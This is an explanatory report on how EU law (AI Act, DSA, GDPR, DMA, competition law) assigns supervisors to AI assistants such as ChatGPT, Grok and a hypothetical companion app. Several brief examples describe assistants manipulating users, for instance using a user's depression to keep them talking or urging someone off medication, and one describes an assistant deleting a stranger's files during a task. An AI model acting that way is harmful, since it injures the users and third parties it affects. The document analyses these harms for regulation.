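# Who oversees an AI assistant under EU law

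## The laws, the authorities and the parts of an assistant

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI or Grok, is a software product that answers requests in ordinary language and may also search the web, remember earlier conversations or carry out tasks for its user. The European Union has no single law or regulator for such products. As of December 2026, five bodies of law can apply to one assistant at once: the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the competition rules of the EU treaties. Each gives powers to different authorities, some in Brussels and some in the 27 member states.

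On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT under the DSA and became its supervisor under that law, which had not covered an AI chatbot before, as Schumacher (2026) reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Data protection authorities kept their powers over the conversations that OpenAI stores, and the Commission's AI Office kept its powers over the model.

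Five cases cover most of the ways in which the laws meet:

- ChatGPT, for which OpenAI makes both the underlying model and the product.
- Gemini on Android phones, where Google owns the assistant and also the operating system beneath it.
- Meta AI in WhatsApp, an assistant inside a messaging app of the same group.
- Grok in X, an assistant that can answer in public on a social network under the same ownership.
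- A companion app for emotional conversation, from an invented small firm that runs it on another company's model.

### The parts of an assistant

For legal purposes, an assistant has several parts. At its core is a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and on which many different products can run. The AI Act calls the product that people use an "AI system". *Recital 97* of the Act explains that a model becomes an AI system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. OpenAI puts both the model and the system on the market, so it has two sets of duties for ChatGPT, one for each. With the companion app, the small firm is responsible for the app and the firm's supplier is responsible for the model.

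The Act calls a company in either position a "provider". The definition covers anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether paid or free (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text). A "deployer" is a firm or public body that uses a system under its own authority, such as a school that gives pupils access to an assistant. A person chatting with an assistant at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

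Many assistants also search the web, which can bring them under the DSA. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category written with Google Search and its rivals in mind. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the Commission's supervision over the coming months to answer many of the questions this raises.

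People tell assistants about their health, debts and relatives, and an assistant with a memory keeps some of this information for later conversations. Developers may also train models on text that contains personal data. The GDPR covers all of this, whichever of the other laws also apply.

An AI assistant is often built into another product, such as a phone's operating system, a messaging app, a search page or a social network. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) lists ten types of "core platform service", including search engines, operating systems, messaging services and virtual assistants. It defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests and, on that basis, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. Whether a particular assistant is a separate service or a feature of its host product is debatable. The *Joint paper by the members of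 the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*, from the DMA High Level Group of EU digital regulators, treats both as possible and notes that the answer affects how the DMA and competition law apply.

The last part to consider is the owner. EU law often treats companies under common control as a single economic unit, called an "undertaking". The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, made the choice of supervisor depend partly on whether the model and the product come from the same undertaking. Two subsidiaries of one group count as the same undertaking, but the companion firm and its supplier do not.

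### What the five laws are for

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, works partly like older EU laws on machinery or toys, which set requirements a product must meet before it reaches the market. Graux, Garstka and colleagues trace much of its design to product safety law in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (2025), a study for the European Parliament. The Act grades duties by risk and bans a few practices outright. Under Article 1, it aims to ensure a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights while supporting innovation.

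The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) governs online intermediaries, which are services that carry, store or spread information supplied by others. Its objective, according to its preamble, is a "safe, predictable and trusted online environment" in which fundamental rights are effectively protected. The largest services must look for the risks they create and reduce them, without waiting for a complaint.

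The GDPR protects people when their personal data is used. A company needs a legal ground before it processes any personal data, and it must first do an impact assessment if the processing is risky. After harm has occurred, people can complain, and authorities can investigate and impose sanctions.

The DMA instead aims for "contestable and fair markets" where gatekeepers are present. Gatekeepers are large companies that the Commission has designated because businesses depend on their services to reach users. Their duties under the DMA follow from designation, and nobody has to prove harm in the particular case. Competition law also covers companies that are not designated. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition and the abuse of a dominant position, but authorities apply it mainly after the event, once they can establish what a company did. A dominant gatekeeper can face both laws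 over the same AI product.

"Before harm" describes when a duty begins, not a requirement that an official test each assistant before release. The AI Act provides for an outside assessment before sale only for certain high-risk systems. The laws can also apply together. The AI Act leaves data protection, consumer protection and product safety law in place, the DSA does much the same, and the DMA leaves the treaty rules on competition in place. Consumer rules are outside the five laws but can matter a good deal. For instance, the DMA High Level Group points out that manipulative design is covered by the AI Act, the DSA, the GDPR, the DMA and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law.

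Graux and colleagues conclude that each of the EU's digital laws is well targeted on its own, but that applying them together to the same companies creates difficulty. They were asked to study the competitiveness of European AI firms, so they give a lot of weight to duplicated duties. For safety, it also matters whether these many laws still leave something uncovered.

### The authorities

The Commission has a role under four of the five laws. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, since August 2026, many of the assistants that run on them. Other officials enforce the DSA against the largest services, of which there are 28 according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The Commission also enforces the DMA, and its competition directorate brings antitrust cases. In law the AI Office is the Commission, since the AI Act treats every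 reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. But the roles are still partly separate. The preamble to the July amendment allows the Commission to use information from an AI Act case in a DSA case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

Besides the Commission, there are four kinds of national authority, for data protection, competition, AI and digital services. The digital services authority is called the Digital Services Coordinator. In Ireland, where many large technology companies have their EU base, this is the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The table matches each law with the part of the assistant it mainly concerns.

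| Law | Piece of the assistant | Main authority | Before or after harm | Safety among its aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for models | The general-purpose model | AI Office | Before | Yes |
| AI Act, rules for systems | The product | AI Office for many large assistants; otherwise the national market surveillance authority | Before | Yes |
| DSA | Web search, and functions that spread users' content | Commission for the largest services; otherwise mainly the Digital Services Coordinators | Before | Yes |
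| GDPR | Conversations, memory, personal data in training | National data protection authorities, one of them leading in cross-border cases | Both | Not by name |
| DMA | The phone, messaging app or search engine around the assistant; the assistant itself if designated | Commission | Before | No |
| Competition law | The conduct of the owner | Commission and national competition authorities | Mainly after | No |

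The national AI authorities are the least settled part of this. Member states had to name them by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted eight of the 27 national contact points on the Commission's list. That list, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, names different kinds of authority, such as a cybersecurity agency in Italy, a consumer body in Latvia, a communications regulator in Lithuania and a government minister in Ireland. The Act requires each state to designate one authority to supervise the market and another to approve the bodies that certify products. By June, according to the information site artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine states had designated both, twelve had partly met the requirement, and six had designated neither.

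The September figures look much better. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 72 bodies with tasks under the Act in 30 countries, the EU's 27 and three neighbours. Of these bodies, 41 were market surveillance authorities. Two thirds of the countries had spread the work over existing regulators. Some of the improvement comes from counting bodies that appear in national laws and decrees but not yet on the Commission's portals. Anyone looking for the authority in a particular country may therefore need to check national law as well as the Commission's list.

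### What counts as a safety question

A safety question concerns harm to users or other people that results from how an assistant behaves, such as encouraging a suicidal teenager, producing sexual images of a real person, or deleting a stranger's files while carrying out a task. Whether WhatsApp must admit rival assistants, what a subscription costs, and which assistants a new phone offers are instead questions of market access, price and choice. Only some privacy questions are safety questions. An assistant that reveals one person's secrets to another causes harm by its behaviour, but a dispute over the legal ground for storing old conversations may involve no such harm.

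The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" indicates which harms legislators had in mind. It covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The harm may be direct or indirect, which matters for an assistant that produces only text.

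Only the AI Act and the DSA explicitly include safety among their aims. The AI Act addresses what could go wrong with a product, while the DSA addresses what spreads through a service. Both use the term "systemic risk", but in the DSA it means large-scale harm from a very large service, and in the AI Act it means large-scale harm from the most capable models. Data protection authorities can address some safety questions through the personal data involved, for example when an assistant uses what it remembers about a user's depression to keep that user talking. Authorities enforcing the DMA and competition law have a mandate for markets. Their decisions may change which assistants people find on their phones, but neither law is intended to make assistants safer.

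### Three ways a safety question goes unanswered

A rule gap exists where no law sets a duty. Until it was amended this July, the AI Act did not explicitly ban systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, although other laws, including criminal law, could already apply to the conduct. A rule gap can also be temporary, when a law sets a duty that does not apply yet. The same amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another.

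A competence gap exists when a duty applies but no authority is clearly in charge of it. The clearest example is the six countries that had no AI authority in June 2026. People there could use the companion app, and its maker had duties towards them under the Act's bans, but there was no national AI authority to enforce those duties. Unclear boundaries between existing authorities can also create a competence gap.

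An enforcement gap exists when an authority is in charge but lacks the information, staff or will to act. The AI Office has more than 125 staff, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, but that number includes people who promote AI research and its use in industry. A news agency report, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, put the number working on AI safety at 40. These figures don't show whether the Office has enough staff, but legislators evidently had doubts, because the July amendment requires adequate resources for the Office, subject to the EU's budget procedure. The Office's access to information was also weak, because until August 2026 it could not compel a model's developer to answer its questions or open the model for inspection.

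These gaps have different remedies. Legislators have to close a rule gap. Governments can close a competence gap by naming an authority, and authorities can sometimes close one by agreeing who takes the case. An enforcement gap may be closed without any new law if authorities have the money and evidence they need, or simply decide to proceed.

### The order of questions

To find an assistant's supervisors, one can start with the AI Act and then check other laws. The first answer may need correcting later, because a DSA designation can move a product's supervision under the AI Act from a national authority to the AI Office.

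1. Who provides the model, who provides the product, and do they belong to the same undertaking?
2. Does the assistant work as a search engine or an online platform, or sit inside one, and does that service have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU?
3. Whose personal data does the assistant use, and in which country does the company responsible have its main EU establishment?
4. Is the assistant, or the phone or app around it, a core platform service for which the Commission has designated a gatekeeper?
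5. Does the owner hold a dominant position, or has it made agreements that could shut out competitors?
6. Where several authorities have power over the same conduct, who may act, and what must they tell one another?
7. For the particular harm in question, is there a duty that already applies, an authority in charge of it, and the means and will to enforce it?

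## The AI Act: finding the supervisor of the model and of the product

Under the AI Act, the model inside an assistant always has the same supervisor, but the product can have any one of several. The product's supervisor can also change, for instance when a company replaces its own model with a competitor's.

### The model

Article 88 of the Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office. A national authority that suspects a breach of Chapter V cannot investigate it or impose a fine. It can ask the Commission to act if that is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own tasks. Article 88 sets no deadline for the Commission's reply.

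The chapter applies to every developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Mistral in Paris and OpenAI in San Francisco therefore have the same supervisor for their models, and the French authorities have no special role in Mistral's case.

### The product

Under the 2024 version of Article 75, the AI Office could supervise a product if the same provider had developed both the product and the model beneath it. The article did not make that power exclusive, and the words "the same provider" left some doubt about groups that keep their model in one subsidiary and their app in another. The July amendment, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced the paragraph. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over a product under either of two rules, which have no official names:

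- The same-maker rule, in point (a), covers a product based on a general-purpose model if one provider, or several providers within one undertaking, developed both.
- The large-platform rule, in point (b), covers a product that constitutes a designated very large online platform or search engine, or that is integrated into one.

The large-platform rule applies regardless of who made the model, so a platform that buys a model from another company for its assistant still comes under the AI Office. It also does not require the platform and the assistant to have the same owner. Read literally, it would cover an outside firm's chatbot that people use inside Instagram. However, the Act does not define "integrated". An app that people download from Google Play, itself a designated platform, is probably not integrated into it, because otherwise the AI Office would have to supervise nearly every Android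 app that uses AI.

The same-maker rule has four exceptions, for fields that mostly have specialised supervisors already:

- systems related to products under the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices, toys and radio equipment;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide, insofar as Article 74(6) covers them;
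- systems for the administration of justice.

These exceptions are part of point (a), and point (b) does not refer to them. The AI Office therefore supervises an assistant inside a designated platform even if the assistant falls into one of the four fields. The preamble supports this reading, since it mentions the exceptions in discussing the same-maker rule but not in discussing large platforms. If Google put a symptom checker that counts as a medical device into its search engine, the AI Office would supervise it under the AI Act, while the medical device authorities would still apply device law.

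Two of the exceptions are hard to interpret. Annex I includes the EU's radio equipment law, which covers phones and smart speakers. On a literal reading, an assistant "related to" a phone might be outside the AI Office's competence even if one company makes the model, the assistant and the phone, as Google does with Gemini on its Pixel phones. That would be strange, because authorities that check phones for radio interference have no particular expertise in chatbots. It makes more sense to limit the exception to assistants connected to the function that the product law regulates, but the text is unclear on this.

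The exception for public authorities and banks refers only to Article 74(6), which concerns financial institutions. The cross-reference does not quite fit police and border authorities, which other paragraphs of Article 74 cover. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the Commission's complaint form omits the exception. Someone who relies on the form alone could therefore send a complaint to the wrong authority.

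Both rules apply to providers, and to a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's undertaking. When a school gives its pupils access to ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and the national authority supervises the school. Likewise, when advertisers use a platform's AI tools, the AI Office supervises the platform, and each advertiser remains under its national regulator.

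National market surveillance authorities supervise all other products, except the systems that EU institutions use. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for those institutions, supervises these systems. The AI Act has no lead authority like the GDPR's. Each national authority acts on its own market and informs the Commission and the other member states of the measures it takes.

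### Five assistants

OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the models it runs on, so the AI Office supervises the product under the same-maker rule. Since ChatGPT's designation under the DSA in August, the large-platform rule has also applied. The AI Office remains the supervisor under the AI Act, but the four exceptions can no longer remove any part of the designated service from its competence.

Grok also meets both tests where it appears in X. The company that develops it belongs to the same group as X, and X is a designated platform. Only the same-maker rule covers the separate Grok app. If the group sold X, the AI Office would still supervise Grok there as long as X remained a designated platform and kept the assistant.

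A bank that buys access to another company's model and offers a chatbot under its own name is the chatbot's provider. A national authority supervises the chatbot, because the bank and its supplier are separate undertakings and the bank's website is not a designated platform. Which national authority depends on what the chatbot does. If it explains fees and opening hours, the general market surveillance authority normally supervises it. If it assesses whether customers can repay a loan, it will count as high-risk once the high-risk rules start to apply, and Article 74(6) then normally assigns it to the country's financial supervisor. The European Parliamentary Research Service also lists financial institutions among the areas where a separate authority may do the checking. A bank that uses a vendor's finished chatbot under the vendor's name is only a deployer.

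National authorities also supervise the companion app. The small firm that makes it has users in twenty countries, so it could in principle have to answer to twenty authorities, although these can agree on joint investigations. The AI Office would supervise the app instead if the model's developer bought the firm, or if the firm offered its companion inside a designated social network.

Apple's new Siri shows how hard it can be to establish who made the model. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini models. According to Apple's June press release, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, the assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with the next versions of their operating systems, but would come to Macs and Vision headsets there. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed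 in Europe*, reported that Apple gave no date for the phones. The AI Act can therefore apply to Siri in the EU even though most Apple customers there do not have it.

If the model inside Siri is legally still Google's, the same-maker rule does not apply, because Google and Apple are separate undertakings. National authorities would supervise Siri, and the AI Office would supervise Google's model. But the Act's definition of a provider includes companies that have a model developed for them, and Apple calls these models its own. If Apple is their provider, the AI Office would supervise both the models and Siri. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model also generally becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Outsiders can't apply that test to Siri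 without figures from Apple and Google.

Article 75 also has no rule for an assistant that sends easy requests to its maker's own model and difficult ones to another company's. The same-maker rule refers to "the model" in the singular, so both the AI Office and a national authority could plausibly claim to supervise such a product.

### When the model and the product have different supervisors

For both the bank and the companion app, the authority that supervises the product does not supervise the model, which may have caused the harm. Suppose the companion app encourages a user to stop taking prescribed medication. The national authority can ask the small firm for its filters and the instructions it gave the model. If the cause is how the developer trained the model, the relevant duties are in Chapter V, which only the AI Office can enforce.

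Under Article 75(3), a national authority that cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, despite making all appropriate efforts, can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office must respond within 30 days with whatever information it considers relevant. The July amendment kept this paragraph, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 75* shows. But the paragraph covers only investigations of high-risk systems, and a companion app that exchanges text messages is not normally high-risk. For such an app, the authority can use only the general request under Article 88, which has no deadline.

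The small firm can also complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* is open to companies that believe the developer of the model they use has broken its duties, for instance by withholding information they need. Complaints cannot be anonymous, and the developer may see them, because companies under investigation have a right of access to the file. A firm whose app relies on the developer's model for every reply therefore has good reason to hesitate before complaining.

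Members of the public have fewer options. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* accepts complaints about products that only the AI Office supervises, such as ChatGPT, but not about model developers' duties. People can complain to a national authority about the companion app. Neither route is meant for complaints that a developer did not test its model properly. People who work with a developer can report this anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

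These difficulties are the best argument for the same-maker rule. For ChatGPT or Gemini, a single office can follow a problem from the conversation back to the model without asking another authority for help. The drawback is that the AI Office is part of the Commission, while national market surveillance authorities must be independent, as the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, explains on its page about the Act. In slides that the Council of the EU published during the negotiations, the Commission answered member states' doubts by pointing out that the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, and so is not subject to the same independence requirements. It added that the Commission already enforces competition law and other digital laws, which is true, but the AI Office is also supposed to promote the European AI industry, some of which it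 now supervises.

### Powers over products

Articles 75a to 75d, which the July amendment added, set out what the AI Office can do about a product. The Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority, including those in a 2019 EU regulation on product checks, with some additional powers and limits. The 2019 regulation allows authorities to acquire samples under a cover identity, which for an assistant would presumably mean testing it through ordinary accounts without telling the company.

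A case can begin with a complaint or on the AI Office's own initiative, and the Office may use its powers before it formally opens an investigation. It can ask for information by simple request or by decision. A company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. It must answer a request made by decision, though it can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

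The Office can also inspect business premises in the EU, where officials may copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. Inspections may be of limited use against a developer whose engineers all work in California, but the Office can also order a company to give access to its AI system, explain it, and keep the data and documents the Office needs. Access is particularly useful with an assistant, because officials can learn little from documents alone about how it behaves after an hour of conversation.

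A company under investigation can offer commitments. The Office can make them binding and close the case, but it can reopen the case if the company breaks them, if the facts change materially, or if the company supplied wrong or incomplete information. Before deciding that a company has broken the Act, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to comply within a reasonable period. It can also restrict a product or have it withdrawn or recalled, after notifying the authority of each national market concerned. It must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches, with the company's name.

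Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the consolidated law, lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small firms. For companies under the AI Office, the 3% ceiling covers any breach that has no higher ceiling, including breaches missing from the ordinary list of fines. The Office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover to force it to cooperate or comply. It can recover its enforcement costs from a company that has broken the Act, which may matter because legislators have worried about the Office's resources.

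### Powers over models

The powers over models date from 2024 but took effect on 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), lists requests for information and documents, access to models for evaluation, orders to correct problems or reduce risks, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the AI Act, the AI Office normally starts by asking the developer for documents. It can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to establish compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk as the Act defines it. It can test the model through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, and it can ask for source code. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt an evaluation by warning the Office of a risk. If the results are worrying,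 the Office can require the developer to reduce the risk or, as a last resort, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The AI Act's articles on models do not include a power to enter premises. Where one company makes both the model and the product, the AI Office can therefore inspect the company's offices to enforce the rules on the product but not those on the model. Many safety questions concern both, so the Office's powers may depend on whether it treats a case as being about the model or the product.

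### When a national authority asks the AI Office to act

A national authority may receive complaints about ChatGPT or Grok that it cannot pursue itself. If it has well-founded reasons to suspect a breach, Article 75(2a) allows it to ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The request must name the company, describe the facts and the relevant provisions, and explain the suspicion. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request, and within four months it must either announce that it intends to use its powers or explain why it does not. If it proceeds, it must keep the national authority informed of major developments and the outcome.

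The AI Office must answer the request within four months, but it can decline, and Article 75 does not allow the national authority to take over the case if it does. Four months is a long time when the harm is continuing, although the Office can act sooner. The request has to go through the country's single point of contact, so a country that has not named one cannot use the procedure as the law describes it. An authority in such a country could try to rely on Article 75a, which also mentions requests from national authorities but does not repeat the formalities or the deadline.

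### What an ordinary assistant must do in December 2026

An ordinary assistant is one that answers general questions and is not intended for a sensitive purpose such as choosing job applicants. The table shows the main duties that apply to it and to the model inside it.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the practices banned by Article 5 | Provider and deployer | February 2025; two new bans from 2 December 2026 | AI Office or national authority, depending on the product |
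| Support staff in learning about AI (Article 4) | Provider and deployer | February 2025; weaker since July 2026 | As above |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Provider | 2 August 2026 | As above |
| Mark generated content so that machines can detect it (Article 50) | Provider | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for products already on the market | As above |
| Label deepfakes (Article 50) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | National authority, unless the deployer belongs to the provider's undertaking |
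| Document the model, inform firms that build on it, respect copyright, summarise the training content (Article 53) | Model developer | 2 August 2025 | AI Office |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against attack (Article 55) | Developer of a model with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | AI Office |

Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with Articles 53 and 55.

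Article 50 is mainly about deception. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI. This is not required where it would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The duty to mark AI-generated content covers text, images, audio and video, where technically feasible. Since 2 December it has applied to all assistants, including those released before August. The European Commission reported that more than 180 organisations had signed a code of practice on marking and labelling by the end of July. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties also apply to companies that do not sign, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

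The Article 5 bans that matter most for an assistant are those on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities. The first covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour. The second covers exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so. An assistant does not automatically break these rules because it flatters people or because they use it for too long. An authority would have to establish both the distortion and the harm, which is difficult when the evidence consists of private conversations. The two bans that began on 2 December cover sexual images of real people without their consent and child sexual abuse material.

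The duty to support staff in learning about AI has little effect on what an assistant does. Until July, Article 4 required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI. Now it only requires them to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

Article 55 is the only model-level provision that requires safety work in any detail. It applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if the developer used more than 10^25 arithmetical operations in training, a threshold the leading developers passed long ago. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. Developers must address risks that include chemical and biological weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Because these are large-scale harms, Article 55 is poorly suited to cases where an assistant gives one person bad advice. The developer may also know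 little about the products other firms build with its model. A model can pass its evaluations and still behave differently once the companion app's maker has instructed it to play a devoted partner.

For an ordinary assistant as a product, the AI Act does not yet require a risk assessment or safety testing before release. It reserves these requirements for high-risk systems.

### When an assistant counts as high-risk

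A system can be high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Since the July amendment, a system used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An assistant that explains an infusion pump's settings would therefore normally fall outside this category, but one that adjusts the dose would not.

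The other way is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. It includes recruitment and the management of workers, marking and admissions in education, creditworthiness, access to public benefits, some forms of biometrics, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. A listed system is exempt from the classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. A provider that relies on it must document its reasons before release, and authorities can ask to see them.

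Whether an assistant is high-risk depends on the provider's intended purpose, which the definitions in the text from Osborne Clarke describe as the use set out in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. ChatGPT would become high-risk if OpenAI advertised it for ranking job applicants, but not merely because some employers use it that way. An employer that adapts a general assistant into a recruitment tool can itself become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then help with information and technical access, unless it clearly specified beforehand that others may not turn its product into a high-risk system. If a general-purpose assistant can be used directly for a high-risk purpose and national authorities have sufficient reason to think it breaks the Act, Article 75(2) requires them to cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate it.

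The companion app could also become high-risk through emotion recognition, which Annex III covers and the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. An app that guesses from a user's typed words that she is lonely does not meet that definition. If it used the sound of her voice instead, it probably would, and the firm would then have to meet the high-risk requirements.

Those requirements include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for safety components and regulated products. The preamble to the amendment attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being in place on time. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, with separate rules for systems intended for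 public authorities. Assistants change often, so the exemption may not last long for them, but the Act does not clearly define which updates are significant.

Once the rules apply, the AI Office will also be responsible for the outside assessment of high-risk products within its competence that need one before release. It must have certified private bodies, known as notified bodies, carry out these assessments, and the provider pays.

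### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning about them and within 10 days if someone has died. The article has applied since August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start only in December 2027. Until then, no provider of an assistant appears to have to report incidents under it. Even afterwards, providers of ordinary assistants will be exempt, however serious the harm.

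Article 55 already requires developers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. OpenAI could therefore have to report a death linked to ChatGPT. The maker of the companion app would have no such duty, because it does not develop a model. The company that supplies its model would, if the model is among the most capable, but it may never hear of the incident. The Act does not oblige the app's maker to pass the information on, so the authorities under the Act might never learn of a death involving the app unless a relative or a journalist told them.

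Under the July amendment, providers of high-risk products supervised by the AI Office will send the report to the Office instead. The Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated. For many large American companies, that country is Ireland. If one of their high-risk products harmed someone in Portugal, Article 75 would require the Office to inform the Irish authority but not the Portuguese one.

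## The Digital Services Act: deciding whether the assistant is a search engine or a platform

The AI Act does not yet require the maker of an ordinary assistant to assess the product's risks. The DSA can require a yearly assessment, but only if the Commission has designated the assistant, or a service that contains it, as a very large online platform or search engine. Legislators designed these categories for services that pass on other people's content. An assistant writes most of its content itself, so it is not obvious which category, if either, it fits.

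### The categories

The DSA covers "intermediary services", and Article 3 lists three kinds. A mere conduit transmits information, as an internet access provider does. A caching service keeps temporary copies to make transmission more efficient. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. An online platform, such as a social network, is a hosting service that also spreads the stored information to the public. Article 3(j) separately defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject, and that returns results in any format.

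For an assistant, the questions come in this order:

1. Does the service store what its users provide, or act as an intermediary in some other way? If not, the DSA does not apply to it.
2. Does it make users' material available to the public? If so, it is an online platform.
3. Does it search the web as a whole? If so, it is an online search engine.
4. Does the platform or search engine have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU? If so, the Commission designates it, and the strictest duties start four months later.

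It is debatable whether an AI assistant counts as a host, because the text that people read comes from the model and not from another user. Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in 2023 that large language models are not hosts because users ask for information but provide very little of it. Lorente and Gardhouse, who work at the think tank The Future Society, respond in *Between search and platform* (2026) that users' input is what matters. Users supply prompts and files, OpenAI stores them, and users later continue old conversations. Nobody explicitly requests this storage, but Lorente and Gardhouse think that using a service that depends on it amounts to a request. That is plausible for a saved chat history, but less so for ChatGPT's temporary chats, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days and which people presumably choose because they don't want a record.

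Article 3(j) defines search engines as intermediary services, but the Act does not list them among the three kinds of intermediary service. The Council wanted to list them separately and give them the liability protection of caching services, but the final text does not do this. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that search engines must be hosts because they store queries, but acknowledge that scholars have not reached a consensus. This has not held up supervision so far. The Commission designated Google Search and Microsoft's Bing in April 2023 while the question was still open.

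An assistant becomes a platform only if it makes users' material easily accessible to a potentially unlimited number of people, as Recital 14 of the DSA puts it. Private conversations clearly do not meet this test. ChatGPT users can share a conversation through a link, but Lorente and Gardhouse think that this also falls short because there is no public directory of shared conversations. They do think OpenAI is a platform for "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files, because users can publish these in a directory that any registered user can search. But OpenAI has not published EU user numbers for custom GPTs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the total is near 45 million. In 2025 Meta went further towards a platform by starting to show some users' conversations with its assistant in a public feed.

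### Does composing an answer count as searching?

ChatGPT reads some pages and writes an answer, whereas traditional search engines return a list of links. Tobias Mast, a lawyer at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, finds it defensible to call ChatGPT a search engine, because the DSA's definition allows results in any format (Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*). Recital 119 of the AI Act supports this reading. According to the recital, one way to provide an online search engine is through a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites and combines what it finds into a single output. Recitals are not binding, but the same institutions adopted this one less than two years after the DSA, with chatbots specifically in mind.

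Some websites block OpenAI's crawlers, so ChatGPT cannot search everything, but neither can Google. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that Google's index holds about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. The words "in principle" in the Act's definition of a search engine allow for such limits. Google and Bing also now put AI summaries in their results. If a written answer were not a search result, part of both services would fall outside that definition too.

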